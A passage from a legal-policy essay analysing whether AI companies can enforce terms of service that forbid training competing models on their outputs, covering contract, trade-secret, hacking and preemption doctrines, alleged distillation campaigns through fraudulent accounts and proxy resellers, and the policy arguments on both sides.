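- the defendant acted intentionally to cause a breach or disrupt the contract; and
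- a breach or disruption followed and caused a loss.

An AI startup would find it hard to deny knowing that OpenAI has such terms. But Nadia had already collected and posted the answers when the startup found them, so the startup did not cause her breach. The result could be different if the startup had paid her to collect another million answers.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a customer breaks the usual terms by running queries to help someone else reverse engineer a model. OpenAI's current terms, however, forbid helping anyone reverse engineer its models. It remains unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, since a distiller copies a model's behavior without necessarily learning how it works inside.

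Trade secret law can bind a third party who knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained a secret improperly. But a company that sells answers to the public can hardly call each answer a secret, and the law expressly permits reverse engineering. A developer has a better argument that the hidden reasoning some models produce before they answer is a secret. OpenAI has threatened to ban users who try to make its models reveal this reasoning.

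A developer could also cite a 2020 ruling about a database of insurance quotes. Anyone could request a quote on a public website, but the defendants used a program to collect millions of them. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many might amount to stealing the secret database, even if no single quote was secret. Sending a model millions of questions looks similar. But those defendants had copied part of a stored database, whereas a distilled model does not contain the original model's weights. The Denver startup could add that it saw only an MIT license and had no reason to suspect wrongdoing.

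The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, helps OpenAI even less. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer do not violate the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Nadia was allowed to use her account, and the startup got the answers from Hugging Face without accessing OpenAI's computers.

An older claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's physical property. When that property is a computer system, California requires harm to the system or to the owner's legal interest in it. The social media company X got this claim past an early challenge in November 2024 by alleging that automated data collection had caused server failures and delays. An AI company that charges for each request would find it harder to argue that the requests harmed its computers.

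### False accounts and "transfer stations"

These claims are stronger against people who deceived the company to get answers directly from it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so it may have looked fairly ordinary. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", but the statement it quoted accused the companies of breaking Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

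In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, of distilling American models. The agencies said the companies reached the models through cloud providers, services that combine many models, and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations". They said the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

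The advisory is too imprecise to prove a breach. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. OpenAI released that model's weights under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict training on outputs. A court would need to know which company opened each account, what terms it accepted, and what it did with the outputs.

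If the allegations are true, the companies that opened accounts are in a much worse position than the Denver startup. A company that signs up under a false name has still clicked "I agree", and the lie may support a separate claim for fraud. If the provider bans the company and it returns under a new name, the provider can also argue that the company had no lawful access. Under the hacking law, that argument is stronger than a complaint about how the company used the answers.

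A lab that buys access through a transfer station is harder to classify. The station's operator has probably accepted the provider's terms and broken them. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to share their accounts or sell its services. If the operator opens accounts on the lab's instructions, a court might treat it as the lab's agent, and the contract would then bind the lab. If the operator is an independent reseller, the lab may not have promised anything. But the lab knows that such terms exist and encourages the reseller to break them by paying for access, so a claim of interference with contract fits well.

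The provider might also rely on *Register.com v. Verio*, in which the court found that Verio had likely accepted the terms because it knew them and came back every day. But Verio queried Register.com's own computers. A lab that deals only with a proxy could argue that it accepted the proxy's offer rather than the provider's.

### Song lyrics and preemption

Even a customer who clearly agreed to the terms can argue that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, the contract claim. This argument is available even if the material isn't copyrighted, because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a state-law right to stop people from copying them could undo that choice.

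Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results. Genius did not own the songs, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. Google said it had paid the rights holders. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction of lyrics, which copyright already covers. The decision is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023.

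The many courts that follow *ProCD* usually treat the customer's agreement as enough to avoid preemption, while the Second Circuit asks what the promise is meant to protect. Henderson and Lemley place the Sixth Circuit with the Second and think the Ninth may be moving that way, although a 2017 survey counted the Ninth among the courts that enforce such contracts. The Ninth Circuit's position matters most to OpenAI because its consumer terms choose California law and San Francisco courts. Even the stricter courts tend to enforce a promise to pay.

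Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California took a different approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, so X relied on state-law claims, including breach of contract and interference with contract.

Alsup applied conflict preemption, which bars state-law claims that obstruct the purposes of a federal statute. He found that X's claims about collecting and selling data did this because they would let X exclude people from posts it did not own, prevent people from relying on fair use (the rule that allows some copying without permission), and give X control over material that copyright leaves free, such as user names. He wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". Because he applied the same reasoning to the interference claim,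 the ruling could also defeat the best claim against a stranger who knows about the terms.

Henderson and Lemley think Alsup's reasoning fits output terms closely, and they call distillation almost exactly the same scenario as *Genius*. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Google displayed the same lyrics as Genius, while a distilled model produces new text. X's posts were also already public, whereas an AI company creates an answer at a customer's request, usually for a fee. Alsup also said he was not considering a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies. A provider would therefore have a better chance against a business that had signed an individual agreement than against a member of the public who had clicked through standard terms.

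The ban on competing models is more vulnerable to copyright preemption than the GPL's duty to publish source code. The judge in *Artifex* could point to that duty as something copyright law never requires. A ban on training mostly restricts copying text and building on it, which seems much closer to what copyright law already covers.

### Why nobody has sued

No AI company had sued to enforce its output terms when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, and none appears to have done so since. The companies have taken other measures, such as closing accounts.

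The companies may worry that suing would hurt them. Many trained their models on text from other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, and defend this as fair use. If a judge extended Alsup's reasoning to rule against an AI company, the precedent would help AI companies when websites sue them. But if a company argued for strict enforcement of website terms, others could quote that argument against it. A company that sued a Chinese lab might also have trouble collecting any money it won.

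Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair competition without relying on a contract. A member of the Commission said in 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. The Commission might not be able to prove that, but it would not have to show that DeepSeek had accepted those policies.

Governments have so far relied mainly on talks and warnings. AsiaOne reports that US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The two governments are closer on the technique than this suggests, since the September advisory also calls distillation legitimate and objects to how the companies obtained the answers. Breach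 of contract and fraud describe the alleged conduct better than "theft" does, because nobody owns the copied text. Karim (2026) also raises this problem in *Stealing the mind of a machine*.

### Investment, safety and competition

The economic case for enforcing output terms is that a company may spend a great deal on a model, and a rival can then acquire some of its abilities by paying only for its answers. One US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation also saves a rival only part of the investment, because it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does and still requires computing power.

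Safety is another argument for restricting training on outputs, because a developer who trains on a model's answers does not have to keep the model's limits on harmful use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a ban on competing models is badly suited to this problem, because it might cover a harmless algebra tutor and miss a military planning system, which does not obviously compete with ChatGPT.

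The bans can also obstruct useful work. Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to train Alpaca, a small model based on Llama that behaved much like ChatGPT. Many others have since used model outputs as training data. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five AI companies and found that the rules varied widely and that academics often had to guess what a company meant. A university trying to comply may abandon a project that no court would have stopped.

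Henderson and Lemley find the bans on competition especially hard to justify because the companies claim the freedom to learn from other people's text but deny it to their customers. This is a strong objection to enforcing the bans against people who publish or study answers they obtained honestly, but a weaker defense for a lab that opened thousands of accounts under false names, because a company can reasonably refuse to serve someone who lies to it.

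The agencies' advisory recommends that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. These measures don't require going to court, but a customer suspected by mistake could receive worse answers without knowing it.

A law against obtaining answers by deception would cover false accounts but not the Denver startup. It would not stop an honest customer from publishing answers that a competitor later uses. To prevent that, legislators would have to give AI companies a right over their models' answers that binds everyone, much as copyright does. People already post such answers online, often without saying where they came from, so a developer who trains on ordinary web pages would have no reliable way to tell which paragraphs to leave out.
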